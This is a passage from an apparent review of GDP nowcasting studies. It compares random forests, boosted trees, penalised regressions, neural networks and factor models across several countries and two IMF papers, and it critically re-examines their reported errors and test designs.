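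The trees' true errors were probably even larger than reported. Growth had never been below 5.8% in the training data, which began in 2005, so a forest would have missed the first quarter of 2020 by at least 12.7 points. Even if its other 11 forecasts for 2020 to 2022 had been perfect, its RMSE would have been 3.7. The reported RMSEs for all four versions of the forest are lower, between 1.96 and 3.38, so their training data may have included some pandemic quarters.

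Kernel ridge regression was the best model in the pandemic and among the worst in 2008–10. Yang and colleagues attribute its success to its ability to forecast outside the range of past data. Their version with a polynomial kernel can do this, but forecasts from a Gaussian kernel, which their other version uses, normally return to the average outside that range. Yet the two versions have almost identical errors in every period, most likely because the Gaussian kernel was very wide, which makes the method behave much like a linear regression. Straight-line extrapolation helped in 2020, but the tree models followed the smaller swings of 2008–10 better.

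### What the economists knew

Kruger (2020) writes in *How Fast Did China's GDP Grow in the Third Quarter?* that the Yicai economists submit their forecasts about a week before the official release. By then they have full data for the first two months of the quarter but usually only business surveys for the third. The models appear to use data for all three months, so the economists had less of the usual data when they outperformed the models in the pandemic.

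However, they knew which cities had locked down and could judge how that would affect output. None of the models had such data. Yang and colleagues suggest adding public health data, news and policy changes to the predictors. These would help only if the model could already link them to GDP, and it could not have learned the effect of a lockdown from any earlier quarter.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models contained information that the economists lacked. For each quarter from 2014 to 2023, they compared the two forecast errors in the regression

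$$e_{\text{expert}}=w\,(e_{\text{expert}}-e_{\text{model}})+\varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the weight that the model should have received, in hindsight, in an average with the economists' forecast. The 12 estimates range from −0.08 to 0.16, and only one is significantly different from zero, which suggests that the models added almost nothing to the economists' forecasts. However, the regression gives most influence to quarters in which the model's error differed most from the economists', and nearly all of those were in the pandemic, so the estimates are weak evidence about calm years.

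### A trend or a shock

The tree models for Uzbekistan failed because of a trend, which a forecaster can see in advance and remove by predicting growth. The Chinese models already predicted growth, and a further transformation would not have brought the 2020 collapse within the range of past data. For example, a model of the change in growth would have had to predict a fall of 12.7 points, which was also unprecedented.

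Using quarter-on-quarter growth as the target could still have helped with the rebound. Suppose that GDP was 100 in the first quarter of 2019 and normally grew by 6% a year. A fall of 6.9% would bring it to 93.1 a year later. If it was back on trend in early 2021, it would be 112.4, and year-on-year growth would be 21%. A forest trained on China's past growth could not forecast such a figure, although the economy had only returned to normal. In quarter-on-quarter figures, most of the rebound would fall in 2020, when it happened, and growth in early 2021 would be fairly ordinary.

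The relationship between growth and its predictors can also break down while growth stays within its past range, as US forecasters found when interest rates rose in 2022 without causing a recession. Changing the target variable or using a model that extrapolates would not solve that problem.

### Would networks have done better?

Neither Abdurakhmonov nor Yang and colleagues tested a neural network. The nearest evidence on the pandemic comes from *Performance of LSTM Neural Networks in Nowcasting during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Hopp, 2021), which used different data to compare an LSTM with a dynamic factor model on several economic series. The LSTM was more accurate in two-thirds of the combinations of series and quarter, and its nowcasts changed less from one update to the next. The comparison did not include tree-based models.

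Choosing the right target for Uzbekistan would still have mattered with a neural network. If the target were the level of GDP, a ReLU network could have continued the trend, but an LSTM's forecasts would eventually have levelled off, as the trees' did. For China in 2020, a network could have forecast negative growth, but the size of the forecast fall would have depended on how the network extrapolated from much milder slowdowns.

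## The Netherlands, New Zealand, Australia and Singapore: different winners in similar tests

Broadly similar tests on four small and medium-sized advanced economies produced four different rankings. A random forest gave the best early estimates of Dutch growth, but a linear factor model was more accurate once most of the quarter's data had arrived. In New Zealand, a support vector machine, a neural network and the lasso were almost equally accurate, and slightly better than boosted trees. Tree-based models did far better than neural networks in Australia, and penalised linear models did best in Singapore. The rankings differ partly because the studies differed in how much data the models had about the quarter, how the researchers chose the models' settings, and whether the test included 2020.

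### The Netherlands: the ranking changes within a quarter

Kant and colleagues estimated quarter-on-quarter GDP growth for all 108 quarters from 1992 to 2018. They made eleven estimates for each quarter: six in the two quarters before it, three during it and two, which they call backcasts, in the months after it ended. The table gives RMSE relative to a constant forecast equal to average past growth. Random subset regression averages thousands of linear regressions, each on two to five randomly chosen predictors.

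| Date of the estimate | Random forest | Dynamic factor model | Lasso | Random subset regression | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters before, last month | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| One quarter before, last month | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| During the quarter, first month | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Second month | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
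| Third month | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| First month after | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Second month after | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The random forest was the most accurate method at the first eight of the eleven dates. At each of these eight, it was significantly more accurate than the factor model at the 10% level or better in a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test. The factor model was the most accurate for both backcasts.

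The forest gained little accuracy as data arrived, while the factor model's error fell by about a fifth. Kant and colleagues measured how much each group of indicators contributed to the estimates. Business and consumer surveys, which come out earlier than production and sales figures, had the most influence on the factor model until the quarter ended, when production and sales gained weight. The forest used much the same mix of indicators at every stage.

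Random subset regression also stopped improving at about 0.90, although it is linear. This suggests that the random choice of predictors, not the shape of the trees, limits the improvement. With at least 249 predictors to choose from, a new figure for industrial production enters at most 2% of the small regressions, however informative it is. A forest spreads its weight in a similar way, whereas the lasso can put a large coefficient on a single series.

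Spreading the weight makes a forecast cautious, which is an advantage when the data are poor. Suppose that the indicators give a reading of growth that consists of a true signal $s$ and unrelated noise $n$. The best forecast moves away from average growth by only a fraction of the reading:

$$k=\frac{\operatorname{var}(s)}{\operatorname{var}(s)+\operatorname{var}(n)}$$

The best fraction is 25% if the noise has three times the variance of the signal, and 75% if it has a third of the signal's variance. A method that always moved about 40% of the way would do well early but move too little later, much like the Dutch random forest.

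In Hopp's US nowcasts, by contrast, trees improved sharply only after the quarter ended, because missing months were filled with averages. Kant and colleagues avoided empty columns by shifting each series so that its latest published value always filled the same column. For an estimate made in May, for example, they used the March figure for a series published two months late, and they trained the forest on data with the same delay.

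About three-quarters of the factor model's advantage over the forest in the final backcast came from the 12 quarters around the financial crisis, from the second quarter of 2008 to the first of 2011. From 2011 to 2018, the two were level, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.87. In recessions, the factor model's final backcast had a ratio of 0.63 and the forest's had 0.83. In quarters of moderate growth, the forest's ratio was 0.89, while the factor model did worse than the constant forecast, at 1.05. During strong expansions, hardly any method beat the constant forecast at any stage.

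### New Zealand: data as they stood at the time

Unlike the Dutch study, Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi (2018), in *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, used real-time vintages. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, where they worked, had saved its database each quarter while preparing its forecasts, which gave them 37 snapshots from the start of 2009 to the start of 2018. Each snapshot held between 532 and 634 series. The data begin in 1995, and the training sample grew from 56 quarters to 92.

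The snapshots date from three or four weeks before each GDP release. For the last quarter of 2014, for instance, the snapshot contains the data available around 20 February 2015, and the GDP figure came out on 19 March. Nearly all of a quarter's indicators were available by the snapshot date, so these nowcasts correspond to the second Dutch backcast. The table gives errors for quarter-on-quarter growth.

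| Method | RMSE | Relative to AR(1) | MAE relative to AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.445 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.446 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Lasso | 0.454 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Boosted trees | 0.469 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Reserve Bank's own set of statistical models | 0.471 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.479 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 0.488 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
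| Factor model | 0.517 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| AR(1) | 0.543 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.565 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.608 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

All the machine learning methods except ridge had a lower RMSE than both the AR(1) and the factor model. In squared errors, no method differed significantly from the AR(1). In absolute errors, the support vector machine and the neural network were significantly better than the AR(1) at the 5% level. The network's RMSE was 5% below that of boosted trees, but this gap is too small to rank the two. Under the assumptions used earlier, a test on 37 quarters would detect even a true 10% difference only about 18% of the time.

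The network did well despite having roughly 6,000 weights and fewer than 100 training quarters. Richardson and colleagues averaged 50 networks for each nowcast, which probably helped. The settings for the boosted trees, a learning rate of 0.1 and only 15 trees, limited how far forecasts could move from average growth. If every tree makes the same split, a forecast moves at most 79% of the way from average growth to the average of its leaf.

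Most of these settings were standard values. Richardson and colleagues first tried cross-validation but found that it was slow and produced worse forecasts. Fixed values are also risky. The ridge penalty, for example, was 0.1, which is tiny for 600 standardised predictors. It would shrink a typical combination of predictors by less than 1%, so the regression was free to overfit. Ridge's poor result is therefore due more to the penalty than to the method.

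Averaging all seven machine learning nowcasts with equal weights gave an RMSE of 0.437, slightly better than any single method. Using weights from a regression of actual growth on the nowcasts lowered the RMSE to 0.427. The regression appears to use the same 37 quarters as the test, as did the one by Muchisha and colleagues for Indonesia. Akaike's correction for seven fitted weights would raise the RMSE from 0.427 to about 0.52, no better than the factor model.

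The Dutch study estimated such weights from past quarters only. For forecasts one quarter ahead, regression weights gave a relative RMSE between 1.04 and 1.13, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for equal weights. Regression weights did better only in the final backcast, at 0.81 compared with 0.85.

The published version, *Nowcasting GDP using machine-learning algorithms* (2021), uses about 600 predictors and again reports gains over an autoregression and a factor model. In a summary for the Reserve Bank, Richardson and colleagues say the methods could improve the bank's official forecasts.

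### Australia: a random walk as the benchmark

*Leveraging machine learning for Australian macroeconomic forecasting* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 predictors and quarterly data from mid-1985 to September 2023. Its benchmark is a random walk, which repeats the last observed value. One of its networks, the CNN-LSTM, passes the data through a convolutional layer before an LSTM. The table gives the models' GDP forecast errors relative to the random walk's. The second column uses the mean absolute scaled error, which gives the same ratios as MAE.

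| Method | Relative RMSE | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| XGBoost | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| ARIMA with explanatory variables | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| LSTM | 2.82 | 5.43 |
| CNN-LSTM | 4.91 | 9.93 |
| Feed-forward network | 7.36 | 11.33 |
| Average of forest and XGBoost | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the tree methods are superior and that the deep networks did not reach comparable accuracy. However, the trees' advantage over the random walk benchmark is doubtful. Both tree methods had a lower RMSE than the random walk but a higher absolute error, which means that the random walk did better in typical quarters and much worse in a few extreme ones. The pandemic would have this effect, because a forecast that repeats the last quarter's growth misses the collapse, and then misses the rebound by the size of the collapse and the rebound together.

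A random walk is also an easy benchmark for growth rates. If growth has a correlation of $\rho$ from one quarter to the next, then

$$\frac{\text{RMSE of the random walk}}{\text{RMSE of a constant equal to average growth}}=\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With no correlation, the ratio is 1.41. The forest's 0.68 would then be 0.96 relative to the constant, and XGBoost's 0.77 would be 1.09. By the same calculation, a network that had learned only average growth would score about 0.71, so the networks' scores of 2.8 to 7.4 suggest that something went wrong in training. Li and colleagues publish their settings for the trees but not for the networks.

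The error for the average of the two tree methods, 0.13, is too low to believe. Averaging forecasts with errors of 0.68 and 0.77 can give an error of 0.13 only if the two methods' errors have a correlation of −0.95, by the formula used for Indonesia. Two tree methods trained on the same data would usually miss in the same direction. Scoring the average on its own training data could produce such a figure, since XGBoost with 489 trees can fit past data almost exactly. Li and colleagues do not state the forecast horizon or which quarters they used for testing, and their text gives the average's error as 0.114 instead. Their results are therefore weak evidence about both trees and networks.

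### Singapore: four quarters decide the ranking

Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Macerata, compared nine methods for nowcasting Singapore's quarter-on-quarter GDP growth. Attolico kept 58 of 95 candidate variables and added five markers for seasons and past shocks, which gave 63 predictors. The data run from 1990 to mid-2023, and the last 26 quarters are the test set. Before each nowcast, an automated search tried up to 60 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest error over the latest 12 quarters. Attolico then refitted the model on all the earlier data.

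The table gives RMSE in percentage points. Principal component regression, like partial least squares, condenses the predictors into a few combinations. The AR(3) errors are calculated from the ratios in the thesis. For the elastic net, Attolico reports an overall RMSE of 1.009, but the mean squared error of 1.669 beside it implies an RMSE of 1.29.

| Method | All 26 quarters | 2017–19 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 | Without 2020 |
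|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 1.29 | 0.77 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 1.15 |
| Ridge regression | 1.45 | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| Principal component regression | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.53 |
| Partial least squares | 1.47 | 0.76 | 2.30 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Lasso | 2.23 | 0.63 | 5.10 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| GRU network | 2.33 | 0.64 | 5.45 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.58 | 0.86 | 5.99 | 1.43 | 1.16 |
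| Random forest | 2.65 | 0.98 | 5.83 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| Feed-forward network | 2.82 | 0.88 | 6.45 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| AR(3) | 3.51 | 1.88 | 7.72 | 1.96 | 1.92 |

Over all 26 quarters, the elastic net and ridge regression performed best, and the GRU was the only neural model to beat the random forest. Attolico writes that neural models consistently outperformed the random forest, but the feed-forward network did so only outside the pandemic.

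The four quarters of 2020 account for 84% of the GRU's total squared error and 74% of the forest's. Without those quarters, the GRU moves from sixth place to first, and principal component regression falls from third to last. Trees and GRUs extrapolate poorly, but the lasso, which is linear, also failed in 2020.

Attolico reports that the best methods beat all the benchmarks with very high statistical significance. For the elastic net against the AR(3), the reported statistic is equivalent to a Diebold-Mariano value of 5.2. But the published errors imply that about 81% of the elastic net's gain comes from four quarters. With a gain this uneven, the statistic could not exceed about 2.8 without a correction for serial correlation, so the reported significance depends heavily on that correction.

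A combination that weights each method by its recent accuracy had an RMSE of only 0.61 in 2020. Attolico had first dropped the forest, XGBoost and the feed-forward network because of their errors over the whole test period. These three methods had the largest errors in 2020, so the combination benefited from hindsight.

### Predictors that contain the answer

Some of the Singapore predictors come from the same accounts as GDP. Employee compensation, gross operating surplus (roughly, profits) and taxes less subsidies on production are the components of GDP when it is measured by income. Attolico treats them as indicators for the quarter being estimated, but a forecaster would not normally have them before GDP itself. The Indonesian study by Widjaja and colleagues had the same problem with the components of GDP when it is measured by spending.

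Another predictor, unit labour cost, is total pay divided by real output. Therefore, approximately,

$$\text{growth in output}\approx\text{growth in pay}-\text{growth in unit labour cost}$$

If pay rises by 5% and unit labour cost by 3%, output has risen by about 2%. A linear model can capture this with two coefficients of opposite sign, whereas a tree has to approximate it with many steps. Before the pandemic, the lasso's average coefficients were 3.10 on pay and −3.08 on unit labour cost, with predictors on the same scale. Ridge's were similar, and the GRU also relied on both series. Neither series was among the forest's ten most important predictors, where industrial production and air cargo ranked highest.

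This relationship may help explain why the lasso and the GRU were the most accurate methods from 2017 to 2019. It cannot explain the elastic net's lead, because the elastic net made little use of the pair. But the elastic net's second most important predictor was gross operating surplus, which is also released with GDP. The linear models' success in Singapore is therefore weaker evidence about real nowcasting than the Dutch and New Zealand results.

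### Which differences could explain the rankings

| | Training quarters, first and last forecast | Predictors | Test quarters | Choice of settings | 2020 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 24 and 130 | 83 monthly series | 108 | Tuned for each forecast or averaged over several values | No |
| New Zealand | 56 and 92 | 532 to 634 | 37 | Mostly fixed | No |
| Australia | Not stated, 154 quarters in all | 16 | Not stated | Tuned, but published only for trees | Not stated |
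| Singapore | 108 and 133 | 63 | 26 | Tuned for each forecast | Yes |

Including 2020 changes how the methods rank in Singapore. It does not explain why the random forest did well in the Netherlands and badly in Singapore, because the forest ranks eighth of nine in Singapore with or without 2020.

The amount of data available for the quarter better explains that contrast. The Dutch forest led when data were scarce and fell behind the lasso and the factor model when the data were nearly complete. Attolico's models had complete data for the quarter, including some that a forecaster would lack, and most of the linear ones beat the forest. New Zealand's nowcasts were also made late in the process, and there the lasso was slightly ahead of boosted trees. The three results are consistent, although Richardson and colleagues did not test a forest.

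Differences in tuning probably explain why ridge regression was the weakest machine learning method in New Zealand but the second best in Singapore. The New Zealand test used a fixed, very small penalty, while Attolico chose the penalty again each quarter for Singapore. Unequal tuning may also have contributed to the gap between trees and networks in Australia, but this can't be checked without the networks' settings.

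The effects of sample length and the number of predictors cannot be separated here, because both change from country to country along with everything else. The feed-forward network was almost level with the best method in New Zealand but seventh of nine in Singapore, even without 2020. Yet Singapore had more training quarters and about a tenth as many predictors, which would by themselves favour networks. Averaging 50 networks, the calmer test period or chance may explain the difference. To find out, a researcher would have to change one factor at a time on the same data, as Chu and Qureshi did with their three sets of predictors.

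## The IMF comparison: simulated data and six countries

The IMF working paper *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) tests nowcasting methods on simulated data and then on data from six countries. In a simulation, researchers can change one feature of the data at a time, which they cannot do when comparing real countries.

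The IMF comparison concludes that traditional models tend to outperform machine learning methods, and that bridge equations and dynamic factor models perform best on real data. It finds that the lasso and the elastic net are the best machine learning methods, and that they can perform best overall when GDP series are long and indicators plentiful. It argues that more complex methods overfit short GDP series. The results favour the elastic net over trees and neural networks, but the evidence for preferring traditional models to the elastic net is weaker, because the published forecast errors of the traditional models contradict each other.

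### An artificial economy

The simulation creates data in four steps:

1. Generate five monthly factors that drive GDP and three that do not. Each follows an AR(1) with a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Combine the five GDP factors with random weights and add noise, to make each of five hidden monthly series.
3. Combine all eight factors in the same way to make 120 indicators, each with its own noise.
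4. Calculate quarterly GDP growth from the hidden series.

In the linear version, growth is

$$
\begin{aligned}
y=1.2&+0.5x_{1,0}+0.5x_{1,1}+0.5x_{1,2}\\
&+0.3x_{2,0}+0.6x_{2,1}+0.4x_{2,2}\\
&-0.25x_{3,0}-0.2x_{3,1}-0.3x_{3,2}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is hidden series $i$, $m$ months before the end of the quarter. The models see only the indicators, which are informative because they share factors with the hidden series. A second version adds the squares of $x_2$, with coefficients of 0.02 to 0.05. A third also adds the products $x_3x_4$ and $x_4x_5$.

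Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn generated 500 datasets for each of nine lengths, from 40 to 200 quarters. They trained the models on a random 70% of the quarters and tested them on the rest. They gave most machine learning methods all the indicators, but gave the traditional models and the neural network a smaller, automatically chosen set with at most one predictor for every five quarters.

The three-pass regression filter, a relative of the factor model, usually performed best. It first regresses growth on each indicator separately and keeps the slopes. Then, for each quarter, it regresses the indicators' values on those slopes to get one number, the factor. For example, if three indicators have slopes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 and values of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 for that quarter, the values are twice the slopes, so the factor is 2. Finally, the filter regresses growth on the factor.

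The table shows RMSE relative to an AR(1) with 40 and 200 quarters of data.

| Method | Linear, 40 | Linear, 200 | Squares, 40 | Squares, 200 | Squares and products, 40 | Squares and products, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass filter | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
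| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Single tree | 1.13 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

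The elastic net beat the filter only in the linear version with at least 120 quarters of data. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn tested boosted trees and the LSTM only on the six countries, so the simulation results don't include them.

### How the design favours some methods

*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that choices about how to generate data can make almost any method look superior, even unintentionally. In the IMF comparison, the simulated economy closely matches the one for which Kelly and Pruitt (2011) designed the winning method in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*. They assume that some factors drive both the predictors and the target, others drive only the predictors, and the target is linear in the relevant factors. They prove that under these conditions the filter approaches the best possible forecast as the numbers of predictors and quarters grow.

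The simulated economy is also mostly linear, even in the versions meant to be nonlinear. With the published coefficients, squared terms account for only about 1% of the variance of growth in the second version. In the third, squared terms and products together account for about 15%, and most of that comes from noise that can't be predicted from any indicator. A method that learned the predictable part perfectly would have an RMSE only about 7% below the best linear forecast's. The design also has none of the jumps that trees fit well.

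However, the results do not fit the published equations. In the linear version, noise in the hidden series makes up about a quarter of the variance of growth, so no method should have a relative RMSE below about 0.5, but the elastic net's is 0.37. The first two versions should also give nearly identical results, yet the elastic net's error doubles between them. The code probably differed from the equations, so the simulated economy may have been more nonlinear than the published equations suggest.

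### Which methods overfitted

The simulation gives little support to the idea that complexity is the main danger in short samples. With 70 quarters or fewer, the random forest beat the bridge equation in all three versions. It never did worse than the dynamic factor model, whatever the sample length. These are the two traditional models the paper recommends for real data.

With 40 quarters, the bridge equation could have eight predictors and only 28 training quarters. Estimating that many coefficients raises the RMSE by about 22%, according to the earlier formula for linear regression. The forest's forecasts stay close to average growth, so they rarely do much harm but improve little with longer samples when the relationship is linear.

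The forest's results match those of a support vector machine with a linear kernel in 24 of 27 cases and differ by 0.01 in the other three. Methods this different should not agree so closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The figures look more like a forest's, because a linear method should have improved much more with 200 quarters of linear data.

### Six countries

The country test covers the 25 quarters from the first quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2024. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn refitted the models every quarter on an expanding window. They used revised data and assumed that all of a quarter's indicators were available. Kant and colleagues found that, under this condition, the factor model was more accurate than the random forest for the Netherlands.

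The table gives RMSE in percentage points for real GDP growth, apparently over the previous quarter. The paper rounds these errors to the nearest whole point, so relative errors are approximate. XGBoost and LightGBM have the same rounded errors in every country, so they share a column.

| Country | Quarters before the test | Indicators | ARIMA | Bridge | Factor model | Elastic net | Forest | Boosted trees | Feed-forward network | LSTM |
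|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 71 | 77 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| India | 67 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 15 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Türkiye | 51 | 55 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The bridge equation's RMSE is about a third of the ARIMA model's in China, France and Vietnam, and about three-quarters in Mauritius. The elastic net beats the forest, both kinds of boosting and both networks in every country. The simulation was a poor guide to the rankings on real data. The three-pass filter, which was clearly the best model in the simulation, is not the sole best model in any country, while the factor model rose from near the bottom in the simulation to the top on real data.

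The claim that the lasso and the elastic net do best with long series and rich indicators has little support here beyond the results for Türkiye. The paper's introduction lists Türkiye and India as the countries where they did best, but its results section lists Türkiye and Mauritius. In India, the factor model and the bridge equation had lower errors. Mauritius has the shortest series and the fewest indicators, and the elastic net only tied there. France has the longest series and 77 indicators, but the elastic net did no better there than the bridge equation.

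### Errors that do not add up

The paper also reports errors for the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022. Since these are part of the full test, their squared errors set a minimum for the overall RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{all}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\tfrac{12}{25}}\;\text{RMSE}_{\text{2020–22}}\approx 0.69\;\text{RMSE}_{\text{2020–22}}$$

In India, the bridge equation and the factor model each have an RMSE of 10 points for 2020 to 2022. Their overall RMSEs must therefore be at least 6.5 points, even allowing for rounding, but the paper gives 3 and 2. The bridge equation's figures also conflict in Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam, and the factor model's figures conflict in China and Türkiye. The machine learning methods' figures show no such conflict in any country.

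The overall and pandemic figures cannot both be correct. If the pandemic figures are right, the elastic net beat both traditional models in India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam during those years, and the main conclusion would be wrong for most of the countries. The ARIMA benchmark has a similar problem. In Mauritius, its RMSE is 8 points overall but 1 point during the pandemic, which would mean errors of about 11 points in the calm quarters. The paper's claim that no model beat ARIMA in India, Mauritius and Vietnam during the pandemic is therefore also doubtful.

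The pandemic could also explain the trees' poor results. Nearly all of the Indian forest's squared error comes from 2020 to 2022. A forest cannot forecast growth outside the range of past growth, so it would have failed in those quarters even without overfitting. In a separate test on Türkiye from 2012 to 2017, a more stable period, the forest came second, behind the bridge equation and ahead of the factor model. Bolhuis and Rayner (2020) had reported that machine learning reduced forecast errors for Türkiye by at least 30% relative to traditional models. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn attribute the disagreement to different indicators and sample lengths, but the test period probably matters too.

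### Unequal tuning and choice of predictors

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that researchers may implement less familiar methods less well. In the IMF paper, tuning varied widely between methods. The elastic net had 3,150 combinations of settings, XGBoost and LightGBM had 18 each, and the feed-forward network had 12. The LSTM had five random tries, although the permitted numbers of layers and units alone allow 584 designs.

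Some unlisted settings may also have mattered. By default, LightGBM requires 20 observations in each leaf, so it cannot split the data with fewer than 40 quarters. Mauritius never had that many quarters for training. If Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn kept the default, LightGBM forecast average growth for Mauritius.

The feed-forward network's simulated results are just as odd. Its error did not fall at all when the sample grew from 40 to 200 quarters, although more data should reduce overfitting. The network was probably fitted with R's nnet function, which restricts forecasts to between 0 and 1 unless the user changes a setting, and the paper does not mention changing it. Average growth in the linear simulation is 1.2, so a restricted network would do little better than a constant.

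The traditional models had a different advantage on real data. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn chose these models' predictors by judgement, starting from those the lasso had selected and then adding and dropping variables to find the lowest RMSE. They do not say whether this was the RMSE on the test quarters. If it was, hindsight could explain much of the traditional models' lead. If someone tried 100 equally good models whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, and reported the lowest RMSE over 25 quarters, that RMSE would be about 21% too low on average. The machine learning methods had a much smaller advantage of this kind. The paper reports their results for the better of two ways of converting monthly data, which would lower the RMSE by about 5% on the same assumptions.

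Choosing predictors by judgement can also help machine learning. In *Parameter Proliferation in Nowcasting*, Cashin, Han and colleagues (2025) started with 166 variables for China and tested nowcasts from 2020 to early 2023. The lasso was the best method, but only when they used economic judgement to choose variables and restricted the signs of the coefficients. Bridge models with well-chosen variables were almost as accurate.

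Better regularisation might stop networks from overfitting without making their forecasts much more accurate. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used deep networks to forecast US unemployment one month ahead. Penalties and careful validation prevented overfitting, but nonlinearity brought only limited gains. Monthly unemployment provides three times as many observations as quarterly GDP, so this was an easier test for networks.

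### The IMF's more optimistic paper of 2018

Seven years earlier, *An Algorithmic Crystal Ball* (Jung, Patnam and Ter-Martirosyan, 2018), another IMF working paper, had reported large gains from machine learning. It forecast year-on-year GDP growth one quarter ahead in seven countries, using an elastic net, a simple recurrent network and Super Learner, which weights the forecasts of ten methods by their accuracy in cross-validation. Those ten methods include a random forest, a feed-forward network and the elastic net.

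Their main benchmark was the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The table gives RMSE in percentage points and includes an autoregression they added for a longer test period.

| Country | IMF, 2010–16 | Recurrent network, 2010–16 | Elastic net, 2010–16 | Super Learner, 2010–16 | IMF, 2007–16 | Autoregression, 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
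| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Germany | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Spain | 1.05 | 3.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Mexico | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Philippines | 2.33 | 1.83 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 2.20 | 1.37 |
| Vietnam | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

The two IMF papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the 2018 paper, by Jung and colleagues, the elastic net also beat the neural network in every country. The papers differ mainly in their benchmarks. Jung and colleagues did not test bridge equations or dynamic factor models, and even an autoregression beat the IMF's forecasts in all seven of their countries. They also forecast year-on-year growth, which is easier to predict than quarterly growth, and their test ended before the pandemic.

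Super Learner's errors are so low that they are hard to believe, however. Adding 2007 to 2009 raised the lowest US machine learning RMSE only from 0.33 to 0.35. Even if 11 of the forecasts for those 12 quarters were perfect, the other could have missed by only about 1.4 points, yet US GDP fell by about 2% in one quarter. Jung and colleagues also used data as they stood in April 2017, while the IMF's forecasters had only the figures available when they made their forecasts. Dropping 2016, the year most open to revision, hardly changed the results, but earlier years had been revised too.

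In annual forecasts, Super Learner did worse than the IMF in all seven countries. Its RMSE for the United Kingdom was 7.65 points, against the IMF's 0.74. Jung and colleagues still report gains in five countries, averaging 19%, by picking the best of the three methods for each country after the results were known. The timing of the data could account for most of these gains. According to the text, the IMF forecasts date from October, when growth in the last two quarters of the year was unknown, whereas the models used data for the whole year. If quarterly growth rates are independent and unpredictable, the extra data alone would make the models' RMSE 16% lower. According to a footnote, however, the forecasts date from April, in which case the models had no such advantage.

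Jung and colleagues also tried pooling data from comparable countries, but this consistently made forecasts worse. Fen and Undavia later found that pooling data from 50 economies, with only three variables, improved forecasts of US growth.
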